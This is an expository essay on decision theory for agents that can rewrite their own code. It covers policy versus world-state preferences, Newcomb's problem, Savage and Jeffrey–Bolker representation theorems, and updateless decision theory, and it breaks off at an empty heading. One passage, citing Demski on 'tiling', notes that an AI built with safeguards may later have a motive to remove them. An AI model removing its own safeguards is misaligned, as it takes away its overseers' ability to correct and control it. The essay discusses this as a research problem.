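# Preferences over policies or over world states in agents that can rewrite themselves

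## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most decision theorists start from preferences between the ways the world could turn out and use them to work out what the agent should do. A rival view starts from preferences between policies. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it could meet, including those that never arise.

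The two starting points are easiest to tell apart in an agent that can edit its own code. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being a program that can read its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, containing all its memories and sensory input, and that must return an output, Y. Dai wanted to know what S should be, so "run S" is not an answer. If the program can also overwrite S, it could choose a replacement in two ways. It could work out which world states would follow from each possible replacement and install the one that leads to the best states. Or it could compare the complete rules of behaviour open to it and decide which it prefers.

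### States, outcomes and policies

The example of a greenhouse controller is enough to define the terms. The soil in one bed is either dry or damp. The controller's only observation is one sensor reading, "dry" or "damp", which is right 80% of the time. It then takes one of two actions, opening the water valve or keeping it shut.

A world state is a way things might be, such as the soil being dry, whether or not the agent knows it. An outcome is what an action leads to in a given state, such as a dry bed getting water. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes how the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on this relation in 1954 by treating an act as a function from states to outcomes. For example, breaking a sixth egg into an omelette is a function that gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten.

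The agent also needs a preference ordering, which ranks a set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the two standard conditions on such an ordering. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Any numbers that preserve the order are enough to represent the ranking, but an agent that weighs risks needs numbers that also represent how far apart the options are.

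Suppose the controller's designers give utility 10 to watering a dry bed and 10 to leaving a damp bed alone. Leaving a dry bed unwatered gets 0, and watering a damp bed gets 6. The 6 means that watering a damp bed is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

Probabilities measure how likely the controller takes each state to be. If it starts out thinking dry and damp soil are equally likely, it should put the probability of dry soil at 80% after a "dry" reading. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. After a "dry" reading, opening the valve has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, and keeping it shut has 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. After a "damp" reading, opening it has an expected utility of 6.8, and keeping it shut has 8.

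So far the controller has compared actions, one reading at a time. To compare policies, it has to consider both readings together. A history is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment, and a policy is a function that assigns an action to every possible history. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, write this as π: (𝒜 × ℰ)\* → 𝒜, where 𝒜 is the set of actions, ℰ is the set of possible observations, and the star stands for sequences of any finite length. In the greenhouse, a history is one reading, so there are four policies.

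| Policy | If the sensor reads "dry" | If the sensor reads "damp" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sensor | open | shut | 8.6 |
| Always water | open | open | 8.0 |
| Never water | shut | shut | 5.0 |
| Defy the sensor | shut | open | 4.4 |

The figures in the last column are average utilities, calculated before any reading. Under the policy of following the sensor, the probability is 0.4 that the bed is dry and the sensor reads dry (utility 10), 0.4 that the bed is damp and the sensor reads damp (10), 0.1 that the bed is damp but the sensor reads dry (6), and 0.1 that the bed is dry but the sensor reads damp (0). Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives 8.6.

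Only one reading will occur, so half of any policy goes unused, though that half is still part of the policy. The number of policies also grows very fast. If the controller gets a second reading after its first action and must act again, it faces ten possible histories and has 1,024 policies to rank.

### Beliefs, values and a rule for choosing

The greenhouse calculation followed the usual three-part picture of an agent. The controller has beliefs (the starting probabilities and the reliability of the sensor), values (the utilities of the outcomes), and a rule for choosing (maximise expected utility). Together these produce a ranking of the actions after each reading. The preferences used as inputs are state-based, meaning they compare world states or outcomes, and the controller derives its ranking of actions from them using its beliefs.

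In this example, the controller follows the sensor whether it picks the best action after each reading or the best policy beforehand. The two methods agree only because the soil and the sensor do not respond to what the controller is disposed to do.

When the surroundings do respond, the rule for choosing needs a closer look, because "maximise expected utility" leaves part of it blank. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an action a, after observations x, as

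EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of that outcome in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The hooked arrow carries the difficulty. To imagine acting differently, one has to decide what else to imagine as different. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay that sorts decision theories by their components, calls the answer a supposition rule and keeps it apart from the question of how to score a gamble once the probabilities are in.

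Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which supposition rules disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box. She put $1,000,000 in it if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

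| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist considers what the act would cause, and takes both boxes because her choice comes too late to affect their contents. An evidential decision theorist considers what she would expect if she learned that she had acted a certain way, and takes one box because doing so would be excellent evidence that the million is there. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor's model of her also computes, and takes one box because if the output were different, the prediction would have been different too.

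If the prediction varies with the choice, taking one box yields 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both yields $11,000. If the contents stay fixed while the choice varies, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one, however likely it is that the million is there.

Evidential and functional decision theorists agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in another case. Suppose a lesion causes both a fondness for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading, an evidential decision theorist refrains, since smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a functional decision theorist smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning. A drawback of their theory is that it needs an account of what would be different if a mathematical function had a different output.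 *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which restates several decision theories as causal diagrams, notes that nobody yet knows how to settle such questions by observation or experiment.

Defenders of taking both boxes know that people who take only one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they reply that the problem rewards irrationality. A critical essay, *On Functional Decision Theory*, says the two sides disagree because Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it, and causal decision theorists do not accept that test.

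### When the chooser is one of the things chosen

Self-modification is an action that changes how the agent will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues model it as an action that also picks the agent's next policy. They count as self-modifying both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning does not count, because it leaves the agent's policy, the function from histories to actions, unchanged. A greenhouse controller that waters less after a long run of damp readings may behave differently in June than in May, but the same function covers both months.

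When an agent's decision rule cannot be changed, a theorist can take the rule for granted and discuss only actions. An agent that can rewrite itself can also choose its rule. Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory learns of Newcomb's problem an hour before the predictor examines its code. By its own standard, it should rewrite itself to take one box, because the edit can affect the prediction. If it first learns of the problem an hour after the examination, it should take both boxes and leave its code unchanged. Its values and its opinion of the predictor are the same in both cases.

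Yudkowsky and Soares count this against causal decision theory because they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. Causal decision theorists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. The two camps therefore largely agree about which policy an agent would want to have before the prediction, but they disagree about whether wanting that policy settles what the agent should do once the prediction has been made.

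Whether an agent has preferences over policies or world states also affects how it evaluates changes to its own code. An agent that judges an edit by the world states it leads to must forecast what the new code will do, using the old code that is under review. An agent that ranks policies has its present and proposed behaviour in the same ranking. But that ranking omits differences between programs, which are the code that carries out a policy. Two programs can carry out the same policy while one takes a second and the other a week.

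Self-modification also raises the question of which of an agent's properties will last. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that building an AI system with safeguards is not enough if the system will later have a motive to remove them. Demski calls the persistence of a property through an agent's rewrites "tiling."

### Three claims about policies

People who favour policies over world states may be making any of three claims, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

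One claim is that an agent should optimise policies. This claim concerns how to choose, and it is compatible with the whole three-part picture. The greenhouse controller, for example, ranked its four policies using probabilities and utilities. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's proposal, selects a whole policy from a standpoint before the agent's observations, and its usual versions keep both probabilities and utilities. The evidence for the claim comes from cases like Newcomb's problem, where agents with the right policy do better. Some philosophers see no real conflict, because they take "which action is best?" and "which policy is best?" to be different questions. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski attributes that view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and rejects it, arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set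 some of those decisions against others.

A much stronger claim is that an agent's preferences consist entirely of a policy ranking, a complete and transitive ordering of all the policies available to it. On this view, probability, utility and the rule for choosing are ways of describing the ranking, not separate facts about the agent. The greenhouse example shows why someone might think so. If the sensor's reliability falls from 80% to 70%, the order of the policies becomes: always water, follow the sensor, defy it, never water. The same order results if the reliability stays at 80% and the utility of a soaked bed rises from 6 to 8. The first change is to a belief and the second is to a value, but the ranking does not show which one occurred.

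People disagree about whether that is a discovery about preferences or a defect of rankings. Buchak describes a parallel disagreement about utility, between those who think preferences define it and those who think preferences only help to reveal it. The question also matters in practice. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai observed that people treat beliefs as open to correction in a way that values are not. He also observed that Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI guided by humanity's idealised wishes relies on this difference, because the AI would replace mistaken beliefs but treat values with far more respect. If the split between beliefs and values is only a way of describing things, such a proposal needs some other reason for drawing the line where it does.

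Cases like Newcomb's problem cannot establish this stronger claim. A ranking that puts "take both boxes" first is as complete and transitive as one that puts "take one box" first. Someone could therefore hold that the ranking is all there is without having a view on how many boxes to take.

The most modest claim is that a policy ranking is the most useful description for analysis. A causal decision theorist who thinks of beliefs and desires as real psychological states can accept this for a particular purpose, such as comparing an agent before and after a rewrite. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* warns that describing the options as complete plans is only a matter of notation and does not imply that the agent has committed to anything in advance. How useful the description is depends on the problem and on how much information the analysis can leave out. Demski's own results on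 tiling are about agents that maximise expected utility, so even work on self-modification has so far used probabilities and utilities alongside policies.

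## Recovering probabilities and utilities from one preference ordering

The designers of the greenhouse controller used probabilities and utilities to rank four policies. A representation theorem goes in the other direction, from a ranking to probabilities and utilities. If a ranking meets certain conditions, called axioms, then there is some set of probabilities and utilities for which one option ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

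Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, describes two uses for such theorems. Some theorists use them to measure people's beliefs and desires from their choices. Others use them to argue that a rational person's beliefs must obey the laws of probability, on the grounds that rationality requires the axioms and the axioms imply this conclusion. Both uses face a problem if very different beliefs and values can produce the same ranking.

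### Savage's theorem

Savage's theorem of 1954 is the most influential of these results. In it, the agent ranks acts, which Savage defines as functions from states to outcomes. Every such function counts, including acts that nobody could perform, and the agent must rank them all.

A policy is formally close to an act of this kind. Suppose each state specifies both the condition of the soil in the greenhouse bed and the sensor's reading. A policy then determines whether the valve opens in each state, and so which outcome follows. A reader commenting on the essay *On expected utility, part 4* made the same connection, suggesting that Savage's "actions" may be what other people call policies, if policies play that role in the problem. But the greenhouse has four states and four outcomes, which makes 4⁴ = 256 acts, and only four of those are policies. One of the others assigns the outcome "a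 damp bed is left unwatered" to a state where the bed is dry.

The ranking has to be complete and transitive, and it has to obey the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, states in which two acts have the same outcome should make no difference to the choice between them. Suppose two raffle tickets both win £5 if it rains tomorrow, but if it is dry, one wins a hat and the other wins a book. Someone who prefers the hat ticket should still prefer it if the rainy-day prize on both tickets goes up to £50.

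People often break this rule in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Option A pays $1 million whatever the number. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 10, and $1 million on the rest. Many people take A. If tickets 11 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to B. According to Bradley, numerous experiments have confirmed the pattern, and many subjects keep their choices even after learning of the conflict.

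Savage's defenders can reply that the description of the outcomes leaves out regret. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than losing a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. Bradley thinks this reply partly saves the principle as a requirement of rationality. But it makes the theory hard to test, because an observer can no longer tell which outcomes people think they are choosing between.

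Savage inferred an agent's probabilities from her preferences between bets. If she would rather bet on event A than on event B when the prize is the same, he concluded that she thinks A more probable. He assumed that this test always gives an answer, that the answer doesn't depend on the prize, and that the states can be divided finely enough that no single piece matters much. From these assumptions he proved that exactly one assignment of probabilities fits all the comparisons. He then obtained utilities by a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed for gambles with known odds. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

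The betting test can give contradictory results. In an experiment Daniel Ellsberg proposed, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". By Savage's test, the first preference means that red is more probable than black, and the second means the opposite, so no assignment of probabilities fits both. Most of Savage's supporters call these preferences irrational, while others conclude that a rational person doesn't need precise probabilities when the odds are unknown.

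### Two controllers with one ranking

Even when an agent passes all of Savage's tests, recovering its probabilities requires assuming that a prize is worth the same to it in every event. Otherwise, its choice between a bet on A and a bet on B may not reveal which event it thinks is likelier. A person who expects prices to soar may still be reluctant to bet that they will, because a £100 prize would be worth less to her if they did.

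Savage's state independence axiom only partly deals with this. It requires that if the agent prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any event she thinks possible. That constrains the order of the outcomes but not the size of the gap between them. A hat could be better than a book in every state, but by four times as much in some states as in others.

The greenhouse example shows how much the probabilities and utilities can still vary. The first controller in the table below is the original, and the second differs in both.

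| Soil and reading | First: probability | First: utility if open / shut | Second: probability | Second: utility if open / shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, reads "dry" | 0.4 | 10 / 0 | 0.25 | 16 / 0 |
| Dry, reads "damp" | 0.1 | 10 / 0 | 0.25 | 4 / 0 |
| Damp, reads "damp" | 0.4 | 6 / 10 | 0.25 | 9.6 / 16 |
| Damp, reads "dry" | 0.1 | 6 / 10 | 0.25 | 2.4 / 4 |

The second controller puts the chance of a correct reading at one half, which would make the sensor uninformative. But it gives four times as much weight to beds whose readings are correct as to beds whose readings are wrong. Its expected utility for following the sensor is 0.25 × (16 + 0 + 16 + 2.4) = 8.6, the same as the first controller's. The other three policies also have the same expected utilities as before, at 8.0, 5.0 and 4.4. The two controllers still match after a reading arrives. When the sensor reads "dry", both assign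 an expected utility of 9.2 to opening the valve and 2 to keeping it shut, although the first puts the chance of dry soil at 80% and the second at 50%.

Bradley's general method replaces the probability of each of the *n* states with 1/*n* and multiplies the utilities in each state by *n* times that state's old probability. The product of probability and utility within each state is unchanged, so every act keeps its expected utility. Ranking all 256 acts instead of four therefore doesn't help recover the original probabilities. Savage's probabilities are unique only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state, and the ranking doesn't show that the agent values outcomes that way.

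Savage's remedy was to describe outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. "£100" becomes "£100 while prices are stable". But the agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as an act that delivers "£100 while prices are stable" in a state where prices are soaring. Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. Savage replied that an outcome is ultimately an experience, and that impossible acts are useful in the same way as construction lines in a geometrical drawing, which are not part of the finished figure.

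Bradley finds the reply unpersuasive. Even the worth of an experience depends on the state of the world, since few people would want to feel amused just after a close friend has died. Life insurance is a harder case, because a payout while one is alive and a payout after one's death are different outcomes, and neither can occur in the states where the other does. Bradley concludes that someone who meets Savage's axioms maximises expected utility relative to some probabilities, but these need not match her actual beliefs. The two controllers support this conclusion. Some theorists go further and interpret such probabilities as caring weights, which measure how much an agent's choices take each possible world into account.

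### One ordering over all propositions

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a framework that doesn't need impossible acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. It also treats the agent as part of the world, which is difficult in Savage's theory. Savage's theory requires states that don't depend on what the agent does. Bradley gives the example of health insurance. A person who buys it may take less care of her health, so buying it can change the chance of illness. Savage's theorem also yields no probabilities for the agent's own acts, which is awkward for a program that can rewrite itself. Installing a new version tonight is one of the program's options, but to plan for next week it also has to estimate how likely it is to install that version.

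In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent ranks propositions. "It rains", "I take the bus" and "I install the new version" all belong to one ordering, and each has both a probability P and a desirability V. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of going for a swim with friends, which may bring on cramp. Suppose the chance of cramp is one in ten, and the swim has desirability 10 without cramp and −20 with it. The swim's overall desirability is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. A swim with cramp may or may not lead to drowning, so its desirability is also an average. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition divides further in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

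The recovery relies mainly on two axioms, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when they are incompatible. Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. The test uses two incompatible propositions that the agent ranks equally, and joins each by "or" to the same third proposition, which she ranks higher or lower. If the two combinations also rank equally, the original propositions are equally probable. Impartiality requires the result to be the same whichever third proposition is used.

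According to Broome, Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that the agent never has to imagine changing how the world works. A Savage-style gamble might have a coin toss decide tomorrow's weather, whereas Jeffrey's propositions keep the probabilities they already have. Bolker (1998) was more guarded about how far the framework avoids gambles. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, he called impartiality a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles.

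The price of the framework is that it doesn't pin down the probabilities. If P and V represent a ranking, so do

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

provided that three conditions hold. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the order of the propositions the same. The quantity cV + d must be positive for every proposition in the ranking, which keeps the probabilities positive. Finally, cV + d must equal 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1.

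Multiplying the two formulas gives P′V′ = P(aV + b), so P′ and P′V′ are both fixed linear combinations of P and PV. When two propositions A and B are incompatible, the P of "A or B" is the sum of their separate Ps, and the same is true of PV. Fixed linear combinations of P and PV add in the same way, so P′ and V′ also obey the averaging formula.

Suppose two equally likely cases have desirabilities 1 and −1. The certain proposition that one or the other holds has desirability 0, so d must be 1. Setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = ½ gives ad − bc = 1.

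| | P | V | cV + d | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good case | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Bad case | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −2 |

The average is still 0, since ¾ × ⅔ + ¼ × (−2) = 0. An agent who thinks the two cases equally likely therefore has the same preferences as one who thinks the good case three times as likely as the bad one but minds the bad case three times as much as she values the good one. If no finer description of either case is better than 1 or worse than −1, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability of the good case can be anything between 0 and 1.

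Impartiality doesn't prevent this, because its test only compares propositions that the agent ranks equally, and the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The factor differs between levels of the ranking, but no test in the framework compares probabilities across levels. If desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, the probabilities are unique, because any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, and c = 0 leaves them unchanged.

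Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* (2018), which develops an idea of Scott Garrabrant's and an observation by Vladimir Nesov, represents this geometrically. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability P and whose vertical component is PV, so its slope is its desirability V. The arrow for the disjunction of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their arrows. The transformation rotates or stretches the whole plane without changing the order of the slopes.

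Demski's example has two equally likely worlds and two paths. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Demski rotated the plane by 30 degrees, but setting a = 1, b = 0, c = −½ and d = 1 in the formula gives rounder numbers.

| World and path | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
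| Left World, go left | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Left World, go right | 1/4 | −1 | 3/8 | −2/3 |
| Right World, go left | 1/4 | −1/2 | 5/16 | −2/5 |
| Right World, go right | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 2/3 |

Going left is better on both sets of numbers. On the original set, the agent's choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in, but on the new set, going left lowers the probability of Left World from 1/2 to 2/7. The ranking therefore does not determine whether an agent treats her own act as evidence about the world, which is one of the most important questions in Newcomb's problem.

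A reader objected that someone who thinks the world is independent of her choice holds a belief that the new numbers contradict. This seems right, but that belief has to come from something other than the ranking. Demski accepts the result as counterintuitive but true, and regards axioms like Savage's, which rule it out, as cheating. Joyce (1999) instead proved a Bolker-style theorem that starts from both probability and preference under a supposition. Joyce offers the theorem as a common foundation for causal and evidential decision theory, but it no longer recovers beliefs from preferences alone.

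Jeffrey's framework is more natural for an agent that reasons about its own code, because it can treat "I install the new version" as both an option and a fact to predict. It doesn't settle how such an agent should choose. Jeffrey's rule was to pick the act with the highest desirability. This is evidential decision theory, which causal decision theorists reject. Broome allows that their objections may be sound against the framework as a theory of decision, but thinks they don't undermine it as a theory of value.

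### Valuing events without valuing whole worlds

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to argue against a common view of preferences. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, an agent's preferences are a utility function on such worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. An agent who values beauty would then need a way to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

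In Jeffrey's framework, a world is a proposition so detailed that it leaves nothing out, and Bolker's axioms imply that no such proposition exists. The agent can assign a desirability directly to "my friends are well." Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

The requirement that utility be computable also rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses it. A program that calculates utility by reading the history of the world can stop when it finds the press. If there is no press, it reads forever, because no finite stretch of history shows that the button will stay unpressed. Demski's alternative is an agent that keeps a probability that it will ever press the button and lowers it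 each day that passes without a press. This agent can value its options without evaluating an entire history.

In her review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy accepts that tying preferences to microscopic physics is a real problem, but argues that Jeffrey's framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would need to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change as evidence comes in. She also points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory from her own field that addresses the problem while keeping utility functions.

 

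Kosoy also doubts that agents need uncomputable preferences, or that working with propositions makes them manageable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite run of days, but no program can calculate the probability that the button ever gets pressed. So Demski's agent can handle the button under some beliefs but not others. Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. By Demski's account, an agent using it would press the button in the simple case, where waiting gains it nothing, as long as it had any doubt about pressing later. If delay brought a real benefit, the agent could put off the press forever while still believing it would eventually stop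 delaying. Kosoy's example doesn't affect the more basic point that an agent can rank propositions without ranking worlds.

### Policies that nothing beats everywhere

The complete class theorem derives probabilities from policies and their payoffs in each possible world, without using bets. Demski presents it in *Complete Class* (2018) as a better foundation than arguments that an irrational agent could lose money to a clever bookmaker, because it identifies changes that would leave the agent better off.

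If an agent might be in either of two worlds, each of its policies can be a point on a graph, with the payoff in world 1 on the horizontal axis and the payoff in world 2 on the vertical axis. Demski's example has a cautious policy at (2, 2) and two bold ones at (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither bold policy beats the cautious one in both worlds. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the bold policies, its average payoff is 5.5 in each world, which is higher than the cautious policy's 2.

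The mixtures of the two bold policies form a straight line from (1, 10) to (10, 1), and no available policy lies above and to the right of it. The line's slope is −1, which corresponds to a probability of one half for each world. With those probabilities, every point on the line has an expected payoff of 5.5 and every other available point has less. If world 1 is less likely than world 2, (1, 10) is the best policy, and if it is more likely, (10, 1) is. The policy (2, 2) is not the best under any probabilities.

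The general proof works the same way. With finitely many worlds and actions, the payoffs that an agent can achieve, including by mixing policies, form a shape without dents or holes. Suppose no other policy or mixture beats a given policy. The points that would improve on that policy's payoffs lie above and to the right of them, in a region that doesn't overlap the shape, so a straight line (or a flat surface, when there are more than two worlds) can separate the two. The tilt of the line or surface gives a weight for each world. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights serve as a prior, meaning a set of probabilities held before any observation, and the given policy has the highest expected payoff under that prior.

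Some of the weights may be zero. Demski at first claimed otherwise, but a reader, jessicata, gave a counterexample. If a forecaster's penalty is the square of the error, giving heads a probability of zero incurs no penalty when the coin lands tails. No other forecast does at least as well on both outcomes, but this one is optimal only under a prior that rules out heads.

The prior also depends on how the graph compares payoffs in different worlds. Doubling every payoff in world 2 leaves the same policies unbeaten, but the line then runs from (1, 20) to (10, 2), and the weights become two thirds for world 1 and one third for world 2. This is the same freedom that separated the two greenhouse controllers. Demski notes that the proof would work equally well if the axes stood for people instead of worlds, and the weights would then measure each person's influence on a joint decision. The reader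 who corrected the theorem added that it shows only that an unbeaten policy *can* be described as maximising a weighted sum, and that the agent may have arrived at the policy in some other way. Demski largely agreed.

A more serious objection, from Garrabrant, is that arguments of this type fail when the agent's choice affects which state occurs. In Newcomb's problem, for example, let the two worlds be "the predictor expected one box" and "the predictor expected both". Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each world, so no prior over the worlds recommends taking one box. But if the prediction varies with the choice, comparing the two policies within a single world is a mistake, because an agent who takes one box is usually in a different world from an agent who takes both.

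One can redraw the graph with the worlds "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither is better in both worlds. If the predictor has a 99% chance of being right, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. A causal decision theorist will object that once the boxes are filled, the agent's choice determines whether the predictor was right, so these worlds aren't independent of the choice either. The theorem holds for both graphs, and choosing between them already requires a supposition rule.

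The theorem also assumes payoffs, and *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) criticises it for starting with a utility function. The essay's own theorem concerns an agent that faces a list of gambles with known odds and whose behaviour depends only on that list. Suppose the agent must also choose a successor without knowing which list the successor will face. If its choice always leads to the same results as its own decisions would have, then it maximises expected utility. The proof again separates two regions with a flat surface, but here the surface's tilt gives the utilities. Because the gambles already include the probabilities, the theorem recovers the agent's values but not its beliefs.

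### What to treat as basic

Theorists who accept all these proofs still disagree about what they show. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) attributes to Savage and Jeffrey the orthodox view that preference is fundamental. On standard interpretations, probabilities and utilities are only mathematical constructions out of preferences.

Easwaran mainly objects that this turns advice into a matter of definition. People usually take decision theory to tell them to prefer the act with the higher expected utility. If an agent's probabilities and utilities are whatever numbers fit her preferences, she can't fail to follow that advice. If her preferences don't match a calculation, the calculation used the wrong numbers for her. Easwaran adds that many philosophers think the standards for belief come from the aim of believing truths, and it is hard to see how consistent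 preferences among acts would serve that aim.

Easwaran therefore reverses the order, starting with probabilities, utilities and a weak principle of dominance, which covers cases where one act is plainly better than another. He then adds conditions under which an agent ought to be indifferent between acts. If she should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C, so the small initial set of required preferences grows. He proves at each stage that the requirements are consistent, whereas Savage had to assume consistency. The result includes every preference that expected utility theory requires, along with some in cases where expected utilities are infinite or undefined. The theory leaves some pairs of acts unranked, and Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

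Bradley takes a position between the two. He understands a preference as an all-things-considered judgement that one option is better, together with a disposition to choose it. On this view, a representation theorem can't persuade someone who denies that choices should depend on degrees of belief, because Savage's betting test already assumes that they should. It can show people who accept that assumption which simple principles their more exact conclusions rest on. Bradley also doubts that choices alone could reveal beliefs, since an observer sees the choice but not which outcomes the chooser expected in each state.

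In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) apply that last doubt to states and outcomes themselves. Investors think of instructions such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, otherwise buy none", rather than functions from states to outcomes. In this theory, the agent ranks short programs that combine tests and actions using "if", "then" and "else". When the ranking satisfies the axioms, the theorist can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that together represent it, usually in more than one way.

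These programs resemble policies, but a ranking of programs can distinguish between two that carry out the same policy. For example, "if the price is low, buy, otherwise wait" and "if it is not the case that the price is not low, buy, otherwise wait" lead to the same action in every situation. Blume and colleagues allow for an agent who fails to notice this and prefers one to the other. They still represent her as an expected utility maximiser, by constructing states in which the ordinary rules of logic need not hold.

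## Choosing a whole policy at once

Representation theorems work from a ranking back to the beliefs and values behind it. Updateless decision theory instead starts with values, adds a method for forming beliefs about what would follow from a choice, and computes what to do. Dai proposed it in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and corrected it in 2010. The original version is now called UDT1 and the corrected one UDT1.1.

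### A program inside its own model of the world

Dai's agent is the program described earlier, with source code S, input X and output Y. To compare two possible outputs, the agent first considers their consequences for other programs. If a program runs S on input X as one of its steps, it will get Y back, and the rest of its run may depend on Y. The choice can also affect a program that never runs S but instead runs S′, which has different code but always gives the same outputs as S.

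This approach treats the physical universe as another program, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so its designers give it a list of candidates, the world programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. An execution history is a complete record of how one world program runs. Unlike the histories discussed so far, it includes what the agent never observes.

The agent's values are represented by a utility function U that assigns a number to a whole list of execution histories, with one history for each world program. If the agent's preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, U splits into a probability for each world program and a utility for each way that program could run.

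McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote out the algorithm in standard notation. Let E be a list of execution histories. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The expected utility of returning Y is then

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over every possible list E. The algorithm calculates this figure for each output and returns the output with the highest one.

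Probabilities can appear in this formula in two places. The weights on the world programs are part of U, and the probabilities in M represent uncertainty about what a program does. An agent can have this uncertainty even when it knows all of the program's code, because working out the result may take too long.

Dai's agent keeps every world program at its original weight after receiving X. An agent that updates on its observations would instead give zero probability to every world in which it could not have received X, and would rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. If a world program neither runs S on X nor otherwise depends on the result, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, so Dai's agent can ignore it.

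### The missing module

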